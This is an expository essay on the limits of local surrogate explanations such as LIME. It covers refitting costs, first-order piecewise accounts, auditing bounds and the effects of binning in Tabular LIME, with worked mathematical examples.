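# Drawbacks of local surrogate explanations: a new model for every region, and first-order, discretised accounts of change

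## How a local surrogate explanation is made, and the two objections to it

A machine-learning model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a loan applicant's record, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. Many accurate models, including deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, have so many parameters that people can query them for predictions but cannot follow how an input turns into a prediction. Such a model is called a *black-box model* and is usually written f.

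Whether a person can read a model depends partly on its size. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict test of transparency, which a model passes if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with enough weights fails this test, and so does a deep decision tree, although people usually call both interpretable. Lipton distinguishes transparency from *post hoc* explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model, often without revealing how it works inside. As Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, post hoc explanation does not affect the model's performance, because it leaves f unchanged.

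A *global* post hoc explanation describes f over the whole range of inputs that matter, while a *local* one concerns a single input and its surroundings. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, gives the example of a model that predicts the daily ridership of a bike-sharing scheme. "Warm weather increases ridership" is a global explanation, whereas saying that the temperature on one day added 60 riders to the average is a local one.

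A *local surrogate* is a simple model g, usually linear, that imitates f near one chosen input. The user reads g in place of f. Fossemò and colleagues define g as a local explanation if its complexity stays under a set limit and its error inside a ball of some radius r around the input is close to the smallest error that any candidate model could reach there. A global explanation meets the same two conditions on the whole relevant part of the input space.

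### How LIME fits a surrogate

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for fitting local surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still describes it as widely adopted. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only f's answers to queries, so the same procedure works on any model.

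Suppose f rates product reviews as positive or negative, and someone wants to know why it rated review x as positive. LIME first represents x as a human-readable vector x′, with a 1 for each word that is present. It then makes many copies of the review, each with a random selection of words removed. It represents each copy both as a vector of ones and zeros, z′, and as an ordinary input, z, that f can process. LIME runs f on every z to get the output f(z). It gives more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted copies, with the words as features and f's outputs as targets. The model's coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on "excellent" means that the word raises f's output among reviews similar to this one. For images, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words. For tables of numbers, the default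 version, Tabular LIME, divides each numeric feature into bins before fitting the linear model.

In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here ξ(x) is the explanation for input x, and G is the class of simple models under consideration. "Argmin" means the member of G that makes the bracket as small as possible. The first term, L, measures how badly g imitates f near x. The second, Ω(g), measures how complex g is, for instance the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. With linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted squared error:

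L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the sampled copies. D is a distance (cosine for text, Euclidean for images), and πₓ(z) converts it into a weight. The *bandwidth* σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance σ from x has weight 0.37, one at 2σ has 0.02, and one at 3σ has about 0.0001. The weight never reaches zero, so the *region* in which the surrogate is meant to hold has no sharp edge, and the coefficients that the user receives don't show where that region is.

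The 2016 paper sets the penalty Ω to infinity if g has more than K non-zero weights and to zero otherwise. An exact search under that limit is intractable, so LIME picks K features with lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero, and then computes their weights by least squares.

This process produces one explanation for one input. With 5,000 sampled copies, a laptop explained one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, and one prediction of Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

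### Why the surrogate is local

Researchers confined g to a neighbourhood because a global surrogate is hard to keep both simple and faithful. A complete and faithful account of a complex model is often the model itself, and a simple model of the whole will be wrong in many places. Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, describe a choice between global explanations that are simplistic and unreliable and ones that are excessively complex. A local surrogate can avoid this choice because a function that curves over its full range may be nearly straight over a short stretch. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) gives the same reason in general terms, that a surrogate simpler than f can stay faithful only if it has less of f's behaviour to reproduce.

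Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME in an experiment. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, and allowed each classifier at most ten features per review so that they knew which words it had used. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A rival method, which first approximated the classifier globally and then took the gradient of that approximation at each review, had low recall. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many dimensions. The result supports local fitting as a way to find the features that matter at the explained input. It does not show whether the weights from one review hold for another, because the experiment scored each explanation only on the review it came from.

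*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a local explanation as a region paired with a simple classifier g that is supposed to match f inside it. If the region contains only x, a constant matches f perfectly, but the explanation is worthless because it adds nothing to the prediction. If the region is the whole input space, one might as well use g instead of f. Useful surrogates lie somewhere in between, and the paper says the ideal size is unclear. A small region also doesn't guarantee a good linear fit. The 2016 paper concedes that there may be no faithful linear explanation where f is highly non-linear even close to x, and it suggests measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing the user the result.

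### A worked example

A model with one numeric feature and a known formula, f(x) = x², shows what a surrogate gets right and where it stops working. Suppose the surrogate takes x as a plain number, without bins, and its bandwidth is small. At x = 1 the fitted line is then very nearly the tangent,

g(x) = 2x − 1.

The line's slope of 2 is the explanation, meaning that near x = 1, a small increase in x raises the prediction by about twice that amount. At x = 1.1 the line gives 1.2 and f gives 1.21, but at x = 3 the line gives 5 and f gives 9. A surrogate fitted at x = 3 is close to 6x − 9, with a slope of 6. It approximates f as well near 3 as the first line does near 1, but at x = 1 it gives −3, while f gives 1.

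The compromise line 4x − 3 correctly predicts f's outputs of 1 and 9, but its slope of 4 is wrong at both points. Within its own region, each local line predicts the effect of a small change in x better than the compromise line does.

The example also illustrates two standard terms. *Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of f on a stated set of inputs. It depends on which inputs are chosen. The error of 2x − 1 is (x − 1)², which is negligible within a tenth of a unit of x = 1 but equals 4 at x = 3. Fidelity does not measure whether f itself is right about the world. *Coverage* is the share of inputs for which a surrogate, or a set of surrogates, is accurate within a stated tolerance. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the tolerance is 0.25, the line 2x − 1 is within tolerance from 0.5 to 1.5, a coverage of 25 per cent. Covering the whole range takes four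 tangents, at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, or twenty tangents if the tolerance is 0.01.

The literature also uses "coverage" in other ways. In the original LIME paper, it is the total importance of the features that appear in a chosen set of explanations. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use it for how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) is closer to the input-based meaning. There, coverage controls how local or global the region of interest is, and high coverage is a desirable property of a surrogate.

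### The two objections

The first objection is that each region needs its own surrogate. A surrogate fitted at x supports claims about f only near x, so explaining an input outside that region requires sampling again, querying f again and fitting a new model. AIhub's *a learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (2021) writes the explanation as a function gₓ, with the input as a subscript, so a different input generally means a different function. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) likewise treats a local surrogate as valid only for a specific instance and its close vicinity.

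The two objections differ in strength. The first, from Visani and colleagues, is that local explanations require a separate computation for every new example. They cite LIME, which generates 5,000 new points and queries f on each. LIME's method for understanding a whole model has the same problem. It shows the user a small, varied selection of explanations, but the algorithm has to explain every candidate instance before it can select any. Explaining 1,000 instances takes fifty minutes at three seconds each, or about a week at ten minutes each. Those timings are from 2016, without graphics processors or parallel computing, and faster machines weaken this objection every year.

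The other objection, which faster machines do not address, is that the user cannot tell where one explanation stops applying and the next should begin. Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, raised this problem themselves within months. *Nothing Else Matters* notes that even when a linear explanation is faithful locally, "it is not easy to know what that local region is", and that this may lead people into error. Britton makes the related practical point that a data scientist could not realistically debug a model from LIME explanations of 10 random records out of 100,000, because nothing in them indicates how far they generalise.

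The objection has less force for a person who has been refused a loan and wants to know about that refusal, because an explanation of one case is what they asked for. It has more force when the user wants to apply the explanation to other cases or understand the model as a whole. Researchers with that aim have built regional methods, which give one explanation for a whole group of inputs that f treats alike.

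The second objection is that even after refitting a linear surrogate for each region, the user has only a *piecewise*, *first-order* description of f. Each surrogate gives each feature a single slope, so within a region a feature's effect is the same whatever the values of that feature and the others. This omits curvature, as in x², and *interactions*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In Britton's bicycle example, temperature matters more at weekends than on weekdays. A surrogate for a Saturday can give temperature a large weight and one for a Tuesday a small weight, but neither shows that temperature's effect depends on the day of the week.

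Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020) state the objection mathematically in *Learning outside the Black-Box*. Their example is a black box f(x) = exp(b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d), the feature-dependent part of a standard model of survival times. A linear method such as LIME could return 1 + b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d, which is an excellent approximation where the weighted sum is near zero. Where the sum equals 2, however, the linear version gives 3 and the black box gives about 7.4. Adding squared terms, or any finite number of higher powers, extends the range over which the approximation works but still does not capture an exponential relationship globally. Crabbe and colleagues conclude that explaining the whole model requires a richer family of formulas.

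Separate linear fits do contain information about curvature. For x², the slopes at 1 and 3 are 2 and 6. The slope rises by 4 over a distance of 2, or 2 per unit, which is the second derivative. A reader can recover it by comparing two surrogates, but must know that the comparison is worth making and choose the two inputs well. With ten features there are 45 pairs that might interact, and to isolate one pair the reader needs surrogates at inputs where one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. So the objection is strongest against an explanation given as a loose collection of coefficient lists.

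It also applies mainly to linear surrogates. LIME's framework allows other families, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* names decision trees as a typical choice. A small tree can represent an interaction directly, for example with a branch for warm weekends, but its predictions change in jumps.

Addressing either objection strengthens the other. Widening the region reduces the number of refits but makes a straight line a poorer description of what happens inside it, and narrowing the region does the reverse. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) describes local methods in general as trading coverage for ease of explanation.

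### Three meanings of "discretised"

Critics of local surrogates often call the resulting account of f "discretised". The word covers three separate things, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

*Binning* replaces a numeric feature with the interval it falls in. A surrogate might then assign one weight to "x is between 1 and 2", so 1.1 and 1.9 get the same weight even though x² roughly triples between them. Binning is a choice about how to represent features, and a linear surrogate doesn't require it.

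*Partition* divides the input space into pieces and explains each separately. The features inside a piece can remain ordinary numbers. GLEAMS, the method of Visani and colleagues, splits the space into rectangular cells and fits a linear model in each. For f(x) = x², the tangents at 1 and 3 meet at x = 2, where both predict 3 and f gives 4. The prediction is continuous there, but the stated effect of x jumps from 2 to 6 at a border that f does not have. Any piecewise description made of linear surrogates has such jumps unless neighbouring slopes agree, whether or not the features are binned.

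*Finite differences* measure change over a step of definite size by comparing f at two inputs. This needs no surrogate and is not a defect in itself. For f(x) = x², two queries are enough to find that f rises by exactly 8 from x = 1 to x = 3, whereas multiplying the slope at x = 1 by the distance of 2 gives an estimate of 4.

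## What theory shows about using one surrogate in many regions

### How curvature sets the number of surrogates

A linear surrogate needs replacing when the slope of f changes. If f is a straight line, one surrogate holds everywhere, but if f curves, its slope changes at a rate given by the second derivative, f″. A limit on the size of f″ therefore limits the error of the best-fitting line over a region of a given width. None of the papers cited in this section contains the following calculation, which needs only elementary calculus.

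Take an interval of length h with midpoint m, and write x = m + t, so that t runs from −h/2 to h/2. For f(x) = x²,

x² = m² + 2mt + t².

A line can reproduce m² + 2mt exactly, leaving t², which is 0 at the midpoint and h²/4 at the ends. Adding the constant h²/8 to the line leaves an error of size h²/8 at the midpoint and at both ends. No line has a smaller maximum error, because for any line, the error at the left end, minus twice the error at the midpoint, plus the error at the right end, equals h²/2. If all three errors were smaller than h²/8 in size, this total would be less than h²/2.

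The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere. For any f whose second derivative is at most M in size, the best line has an error of at most

M h² / 16.

The proof uses the line that meets f at the two points h/(2√2) either side of the midpoint. Its error at distance t from the midpoint is at most (M/2) · |t² − h²/8|, which is no more than M h²/16 for t up to h/2. If the second derivative of f equals M throughout, the line's largest error is exactly M h²/16.

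Halving the interval therefore cuts the error limit to a quarter. To keep the error within ε over a range of length L, each piece can be 4√(ε/M) wide, so the number of pieces needed is at most

n = (L/4) · √(M/ε), rounded up.

For x² on [0, 4], this count is √(2/ε) rounded up, the fewest pieces possible. Keeping the error within 0.1 takes 5 pieces, and keeping it within 0.01 takes 15. The earlier count for 0.01 was 20 because tangents fit less well at the edges of a piece. Least-squares lines fitted to evenly spread points, which are closer to what LIME computes, need 17. The fitting method changes the count a little, but it depends mainly on the curvature and the tolerance.

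Fifteen surrogates are manageable for one feature, but the number grows quickly as features are added. Let f be the sum of ten squared features, x₁² + … + x₁₀², each running from 0 to 4. On a cube of side h, the errors from the ten features add up, so the best linear surrogate has an error of 10h²/8. To keep the total within 0.1, each feature can contribute only 0.01, which requires dividing its range into 15 equal intervals. A grid of equal cubes therefore needs 15¹⁰ cubes, or about 5.8 × 10¹¹. Ten one-feature curves describe the same function exactly, and replacing each curve with 15 straight segments gives 150 segments that are together as accurate as the whole grid.

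Partitions into other shapes can use fewer regions than a grid. If the regions only have to be convex, the midpoint argument still shows that no two points in a region can be more than about 0.89 apart. Convex means that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. A region can have at most the volume of a ball with the same diameter, so covering the space takes at least 1.3 billion regions. This minimum is a few hundred times smaller than the number in the grid, but it is still far too many regions to read.

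Far fewer surrogates are needed if the regions don't have to be convex. Suppose the space is divided into 200 nested shells around its centre. Within each shell, one linear surrogate predicts f to within 0.1. But all of these surrogates give every feature a slope of 4, while the true slope of each feature ranges from 0 to 8. The surrogates match f's outputs but misstate the effect of nearly every small change, and those effects are what the user reads. High fidelity on outputs is therefore weak evidence that the coefficients are right, unless the region is a compact neighbourhood.

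The sum of squares is a hard case because it curves along every feature at every point. A black box that is nearly flat in most directions needs far fewer pieces. Only experiments can show how large the usable regions of trained models are.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The piece count assumes linear surrogates and a known limit on curvature. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a more general result that assumes neither. They start from a definition of *local function approximation*. The user chooses a class G of simple models, a loss ℓ that measures disagreement, and a neighbourhood, meaning a random way of perturbing the explained input x₀. The explanation is then

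g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ],

where ξ is the random perturbation and E the average over it. Eight well-known methods fit this pattern: LIME, C-LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and two that use the gradient of f directly (Vanilla Gradients and Gradient × Input). All eight use linear models and differ only in neighbourhood and loss. SmoothGrad, for example, adds Gaussian noise to the input and matches f's gradients, and as the noise shrinks to nothing the result becomes the plain gradient. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off and match f's outputs, but weight the combinations differently. Two of these methods can thus disagree about one prediction without either containing an error, because they approximate f in different neighbourhoods.

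In the theorem, the distance d(f, G) between f and the class G of simple models is the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G can reach over the whole input space. For any explanation g* in G that fits f well in its own neighbourhood of x₀, there is another neighbourhood of x₀ in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G). The short proof, in the appendix to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, constructs this neighbourhood from the points on the straight line between x₀ and the input where g* has its largest loss. The loss at that input is at least d(f, G) because no member of G has a smaller worst-case loss.

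For x² on [0, 4], with absolute error as the loss, d(f, G) is 2, so every line has an error of at least 2 somewhere in that range. The tangent at x = 1 has an error of 9 at x = 4.

The theorem holds for any kind of input, model or prediction task, but it is weak as a result. The bad neighbourhood may cover the entire input space, which makes it irrelevant to a user who asks about small changes. The theorem also doesn't give the distance at which an explanation fails or the number of refits a task requires. The formula M h²/16 gives both, but only if M is known. Han and colleagues conclude from the theorem that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood, so a reported list of coefficients is incomplete without one.

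The one exception is when f itself belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then zero and a single explanation can serve everywhere. Han and colleagues turn this into a test, which a method passes if it recovers f when f is as simple as the surrogate. They fitted a linear regression to World Health Organization data on life expectancy and explained its predictions for 100 test inputs. SmoothGrad and plain gradients returned the regression's weights, while LIME and four other methods returned each weight multiplied by its feature's value.

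That finding adds a reason for refitting that is unrelated to curvature. The version of LIME that Han and colleagues analyse switches off a numeric feature by setting it to zero. For f(x) = 5x, the feature's coefficient is then 5 at x = 1 and 15 at x = 3, although the slope is 5 everywhere. The coefficient measures how much the feature contributes at that input, and a user who takes it for a slope will think that f curves.

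A further experiment tested explanations by disturbing the features they ranked lowest and measuring how little f's output changed. Methods that switch features on and off did best when the disturbance set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when it added noise. These results support the theorem on the kind of neighbourhood, but the experiment did not vary the distance from the explained input.

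### How much data it takes to check explanations from outside

If every input comes with its own surrogate, someone who distrusts the provider has to check many surrogates. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how much data that takes. In their example, a company screens job applicants with a model, f, and gives each applicant a decision and an explanation, which the applicants or a regulator then pool. The auditor sees n randomly drawn inputs, each with f's decision and an explanation consisting of a surrogate and its region. The auditor cannot query f on any other input.

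The measure of an explanation's quality is its *local loss*, the share of the data in its region on which the surrogate and f disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many inputs have explanations with a local loss above a threshold γ. A region's *local mass* is the share of all data that falls inside it, and the *locality* λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation the provider gives. Unlike coverage, λ includes all the data in a region, whether or not the surrogate is accurate there.

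The main theorem is a lower bound. For any auditing procedure and almost any distribution of data, there is a classifier and a set of explanations with locality λ that defeat the auditor with probability at least one third if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here c₀ and c₁ are constants and ε is the larger of two error tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and γ to be below 1/3, and the proof also assumes that λ is smaller than ε₂². A companion theorem gives a procedure that succeeds with about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²) inputs, ignoring logarithms. The procedure splits the data in two and uses one half to check the explanations of the other. In both results, the amount of data needed grows roughly as 1/λ for small tolerances.

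The reason is that the auditor can test a surrogate only on other inputs that fall in its region. Among n random inputs, about nλ do. If a region holds a thousandth of the data, the auditor needs about 10,000 inputs to see ten in it, and if it holds a millionth, the auditor needs about ten million. The harder part of the proof is showing that the auditor can't get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do this by constructing classifiers for which a few points per region carry no information.

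Another of their theorems shows how small λ can become when f's decision boundary curves. The data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and f gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. For any point on the outer sphere, and any explanation there that consists of a ball and a linear classifier, either the classifier is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball holds at most 3^(1−d) of all the data. That is about one part in 20,000 with ten features, and less than one part in a billion with twenty. The share is even smaller in the grid of cubes for ten squared features, where an auditor would need about 5.8 × 10¹¹ evenly spread inputs to expect one in a given cube.

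These are worst-case results. They show that the auditor fails for some classifier and some set of explanations, but a particular company's model may be easier to audit. They don't cover SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, because it does not come with a definite region. Most importantly, they depend on the auditor's lack of access to the model. Someone who may query f freely can sample inside any region directly, and then λ no longer limits the check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore see no way forward except a third-party auditor with more access. They add that passing their check would be necessary for trust but not sufficient, since a faithful surrogate can still mislead in other ways.

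Query access also lets users reuse an explanation instead of refitting at every input. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) take an existing explanation at x₀ and look for the largest cube centred there in which its fidelity stays above a chosen threshold. Their algorithm queries f at points inside a candidate cube. If the explanation meets the threshold at every point queried, the algorithm tries a larger cube; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. For the tangent to x² at x = 1 and an error tolerance of 0.25, the search would converge to the interval from 0.5 to 1.5.

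The certificate is probabilistic because no finite number of queries can test every point. If Q queries are spread evenly, the chance of misjudging the region's lowest fidelity by more than a chosen margin is at most exp(−QF), where F is the share of the region whose fidelity lies within that margin of the lowest value. If F is 1 per cent, 500 queries bring the chance below 1 per cent. But F can be tiny when there are many features. For the sum of ten squares, a tangent's errors are largest in the corners of the cube, and less than a billionth of the cube has an error within 10 per cent of the maximum. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore also offer an adaptive strategy that concentrates queries where fidelity has been lowest so far. Users can see from a certified cube where an explanation stops being safe to reuse, but certification does not reduce the number of cubes that a curved function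 needs.

### When explanations carry over to unseen points

The size of the region affects accuracy in another way when a method builds its surrogates from real data. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) studied how well such explanations hold for inputs not used in the fitting. They note that the answer for LIME is standard. LIME draws a fresh sample around each input, so a larger sample gives a tighter guarantee, but only for new points from the same distribution around the same input.

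Methods such as MAPLE and RL-LIM fit all their surrogates to one shared dataset, giving more weight to the data near each input. In a narrow region, a surrogate may then rest on very few data points and overfit them. Li and colleagues measure this effect with mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF), which shows how well an explanation made for one input works for its neighbour. They take a real input x and a nearby input x′, use the surrogate made for x′ to predict f(x), and square the error. MNF is the average of these squared errors over many such pairs, so a lower value is better despite the name.

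Their bound states that, with high probability,

MNF on new data ≤ MNF on the fitting data + O(ρ · R · ln m).

Here m is the number of data points, and R measures how well the simple models can fit random labels. R typically shrinks as 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, and is 1 if they all coincide and √m if none overlap. If none overlap, ρ cancels the shrinkage of R, and the bound is useless however much data there is.

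In a simple case from the paper, every neighbourhood covers a share p of the data, and ρ is 1/√p. The product of ρ and R shrinks as 1/√(pm), where pm is the number of data points in one neighbourhood. With 10,000 data points and neighbourhoods that each cover 1 per cent of them, each neighbourhood holds 100 points and the product is about 0.1, ignoring constants and the logarithm. An outside auditor faces the same constraint, because both tasks depend on how many data points share a region.

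Widening the neighbourhoods shrinks this term but raises the error on the fitting data, because each line has to approximate f over a region where it curves more. Li and colleagues tested this trade-off with neural networks on several standard regression datasets. At some widths, ρ grew only as about m^0.2, well below the useless rate of m^0.5, without a sharp rise in error. Over part of the range, widening the neighbourhoods lowered the error on unseen data while raising it on the fitting data. So when surrogates are fitted to a limited dataset, the narrowest neighbourhood does not always give the most accurate surrogate for new inputs.

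The bound applies only to the average over inputs, so it guarantees nothing about any single explanation. It also assumes that f and the neighbourhoods were fixed beforehand using separate data. With high-dimensional inputs such as images, the neighbourhoods used in practice hardly overlap, which makes the bound trivial.

### The reply that a local explanation concerns one case

A defender of local surrogates can object that nobody claimed they would work outside their own region. The refused loan applicant mentioned earlier asked about one decision, and for that purpose the explanation's failure elsewhere is not a defect. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) raise this objection against their own work in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, which measures what an explanation reveals about f as a whole.

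Their measure compares what a user knows before and after seeing the explanation. Suppose the user knows that f belongs to some class of functions. The prediction f(x₀) rules out every function in the class that disagrees with f at x₀. The explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the functions left at the end are, as a set, less able to fit random labels than those left after the prediction alone.

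If the class is all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient of f at x₀ is never informative. Any candidate function can be bent within a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ to have the required gradient without changing its values at a given set of other points. Limiting the size of the gradient does not change this. The gradient becomes informative once there is also a limit β on how fast it can change, which is the counterpart of M for many features. If β is zero, f is linear, and one value and one gradient determine it. Without such a limit, collecting more explanations doesn't help, since a set of uninformative explanations is itself uninformative, as Günther and colleagues note. Their proofs use the exact gradient. They expect many of the results to hold for gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods, but the results may not apply to a LIME surrogate with a wide bandwidth.

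Günther and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that explanation methods themselves probe f around x₀, and that the way to judge a method is to compare its explanations at several inputs. That is a good argument about evaluating methods, but it would not persuade the loan applicant. A better answer is that even the applicant is usually asking about a second input. "Would a higher income have helped?" is about f at an income the applicant does not have. The surrogate applies to this question only if its region includes that income. The objection is therefore partly right, because the explanation need not hold for other applicants, but it must hold for the changes this applicant has in mind.

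How many regions a developer must cover when debugging depends on what they want to establish. Suppose the surrogate for one job candidate gives a large weight to postcode, and a few extra queries confirm that changing the postcode changes the output. The developer has then proved a fault without checking any other region. The measure of Günther and colleagues undervalues this finding. The finding rules out every function that ignores postcode, which is what the developer wanted to know, but it can still count as uninformative because the remaining functions fit random labels as well as the original set did. To show that f *never* relies on postcode, or that a repair has worked everywhere, the developer has to cover every region where the fault could occur. Free access to f removes the difficulty an auditor would face here, but it doesn't reduce the number of pieces to cover.

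An audit usually needs claims of this general kind, and an outside auditor faces both problems. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would be appropriate for audits or under the European Union's AI Act. Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but the mathematics does not settle the legal question. Trained models may belong to a much narrower class than all differentiable functions, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much an explanation reveals about a realistic class. They also point out that a model with limited curvature need not be crude, since researchers have built accurate image classifiers of this kind.

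They propose publishing a radius r and a rate δ with each explanation, with the assurance that within distance r of x₀ the explanation changes by at most δ per unit of distance. This makes gradient explanations informative over all functions whose gradients have limited size. It also lets the user bound the error. For x² at x = 1, the slope is 2 and δ is 2, so the error of the tangent at distance t is at most δt²/2 = t². A user who can accept an error of 0.1 can then rely on the tangent up to about 0.32 away. The provider still has to establish r and δ, and an outsider has to trust those values or get access to check them.

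Local explanations can also come from one shared model. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, explain a prediction by a short list of features whose values almost determine f's output. All the lists come from one decision tree that approximates f everywhere. The tree may be far too large to build, so the algorithm computes only the path that the explained input follows. Each new input needs a new computation, but its path shares its first steps with earlier paths and splits from them at a specific feature, so the user can see which feature separates one explanation from another.

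The regions can also be large. With yes-or-no features and all inputs equally likely, a list of five features describes 1/32 of all inputs, regardless of the total number of features. The guarantee of Blanc and colleagues applies only in that setting, holds for most inputs, not all, and allows long lists if f's output typically depends on many features at once. Within those limits, it shows that local explanations can still be related to neighbouring ones.

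## What theory shows about cutting features into bins

Blanc and colleagues' guarantee applies to yes-or-no features, but most tables contain numbers. Tabular LIME bins numbers into yes-or-no features, so the user sees, for example, "income between 30,000 and 75,000: +0.12" instead of a weight on income itself. Binning changes what the weight measures and determines which inputs share a surrogate.

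### How Tabular LIME uses bins

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse the default version of the method for tables in which every feature is numeric. To explain an input x, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. It cuts each feature into p bins at the quantiles of a training set, so that every bin holds an equal share of the data. The default is p = 4.
2. For each artificial sample, it picks one bin per feature at random. All bins are equally likely, and the choice for one feature does not affect the others.
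3. Because f needs actual numbers, it draws a value inside each chosen bin from a Gaussian distribution cut off at the bin's borders. The Gaussian's parameters are the mean and standard deviation of the training data in that bin.
4. It replaces each value with an indicator, which is 1 if the value lies in the same bin as x and 0 if it doesn't.
5. It gives each sample the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)), where k is the number of indicators equal to 0 and ν is the bandwidth. It then fits a linear model of f's outputs on the indicators, using weighted least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression).

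Because one bin corresponds to many possible values, the third step adds randomness that LIME does not have for text or images. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) identifies this randomness as a source of the variation that other researchers had seen between repeated runs. LIME's *Releases* page records a switch to the truncated Gaussian, so the details of this step also differ between versions.

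Garreau and von Luxburg prove that with enough samples the coefficients settle near fixed values, and they give a formula for those values. The theorem requires that f is bounded, that x lies within the range of the training data, and that the regression has no penalty. The software does apply a penalty, but with 5,000 samples and the default bandwidth it makes virtually no difference. Since the algorithm samples features independently and the weight is a product with one factor per feature, the formula simplifies to

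coefficient of feature j = (weighted average of f over samples inside x's bin for j) − (weighted average of f over samples outside it).

The coefficient compares one range of values with all the others. If the bin runs from 2 to 7, as in an example from Sokol and colleagues, the coefficient shows whether a value in that range raises or lowers the prediction compared with a value outside it. It does not describe the effect of a small change in x, as a slope would. In *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of a simplified version, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) noted that binning removes the obvious link with the gradient of f.

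### A straight line with four bins and with five

For f(x) = x, with training data spread evenly from −10 to 10, the slope is 1 everywhere, and a linear surrogate without bins or a penalty would return 1 for every input. Tabular LIME instead returns the average value in the explained bin minus the average value in the other bins. The bandwidth has no effect, because all samples outside the bin have the same weight.

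| Number of bins | Explained x | Its bin | Average inside | Average outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −5 to 0 | −2.5 | 0.83 | −3.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 to 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 10 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 to 10 | 8 | −2 | 10 |

With four bins, the coefficient jumps from −3.33 to +3.33 as x crosses zero, although nothing unusual happens in f there. With five bins, the coefficient is zero for every x between −2 and 2.

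All six coefficients are correct as comparisons. For example, values between 0 and 5 give higher outputs, on average, than the rest of the range. But a user would be wrong to read −3.33 as "increasing x lowers the prediction". With f(x) = x² and four bins, the coefficient at x = 1 is −33.3 because outputs near the centre are below average, yet f is rising at x = 1, with a slope of 2.

For any linear f, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the coefficient of feature j is its true slope multiplied by

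vⱼ = (average sampled value in x's bin) − (average sampled value in the other bins).

The multiplier vⱼ depends on the bins and on which of them contains x, but not on f. It equals p/(p − 1) times the difference between the average of x's bin and the average over all bins. For the same linear model, KernelSHAP gives a coefficient equal to the slope times the difference between x itself and the average, which is also zero at the average and changes sign there. So the zero and the change of sign come from comparing x with an average, and methods without bins can show them too. Binning extends the zero from a single point to a whole bin or, with an even number of bins, turns a gradual change of sign into a jump.

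Garreau and von Luxburg tested the cancellation on a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10. They explained the same centrally placed input with four bins and then with five, using 5,000 samples and 100 repetitions each time. Changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero, as the formula predicts. They regard this as a defect because a user's choice of discretisation should not erase meaningful features.

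Five bins is not the default, and an even number of bins prevents exact cancellation when the data are symmetric. Skewed data can still cause exact cancellation with four bins. Suppose a lender's model is linear in income, and the sampled incomes in the four bins average 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000. For an applicant in the third bin, the other three bins together also average 50,000, so the surrogate gives income a coefficient of zero, however steeply the applicant's score rises with income.

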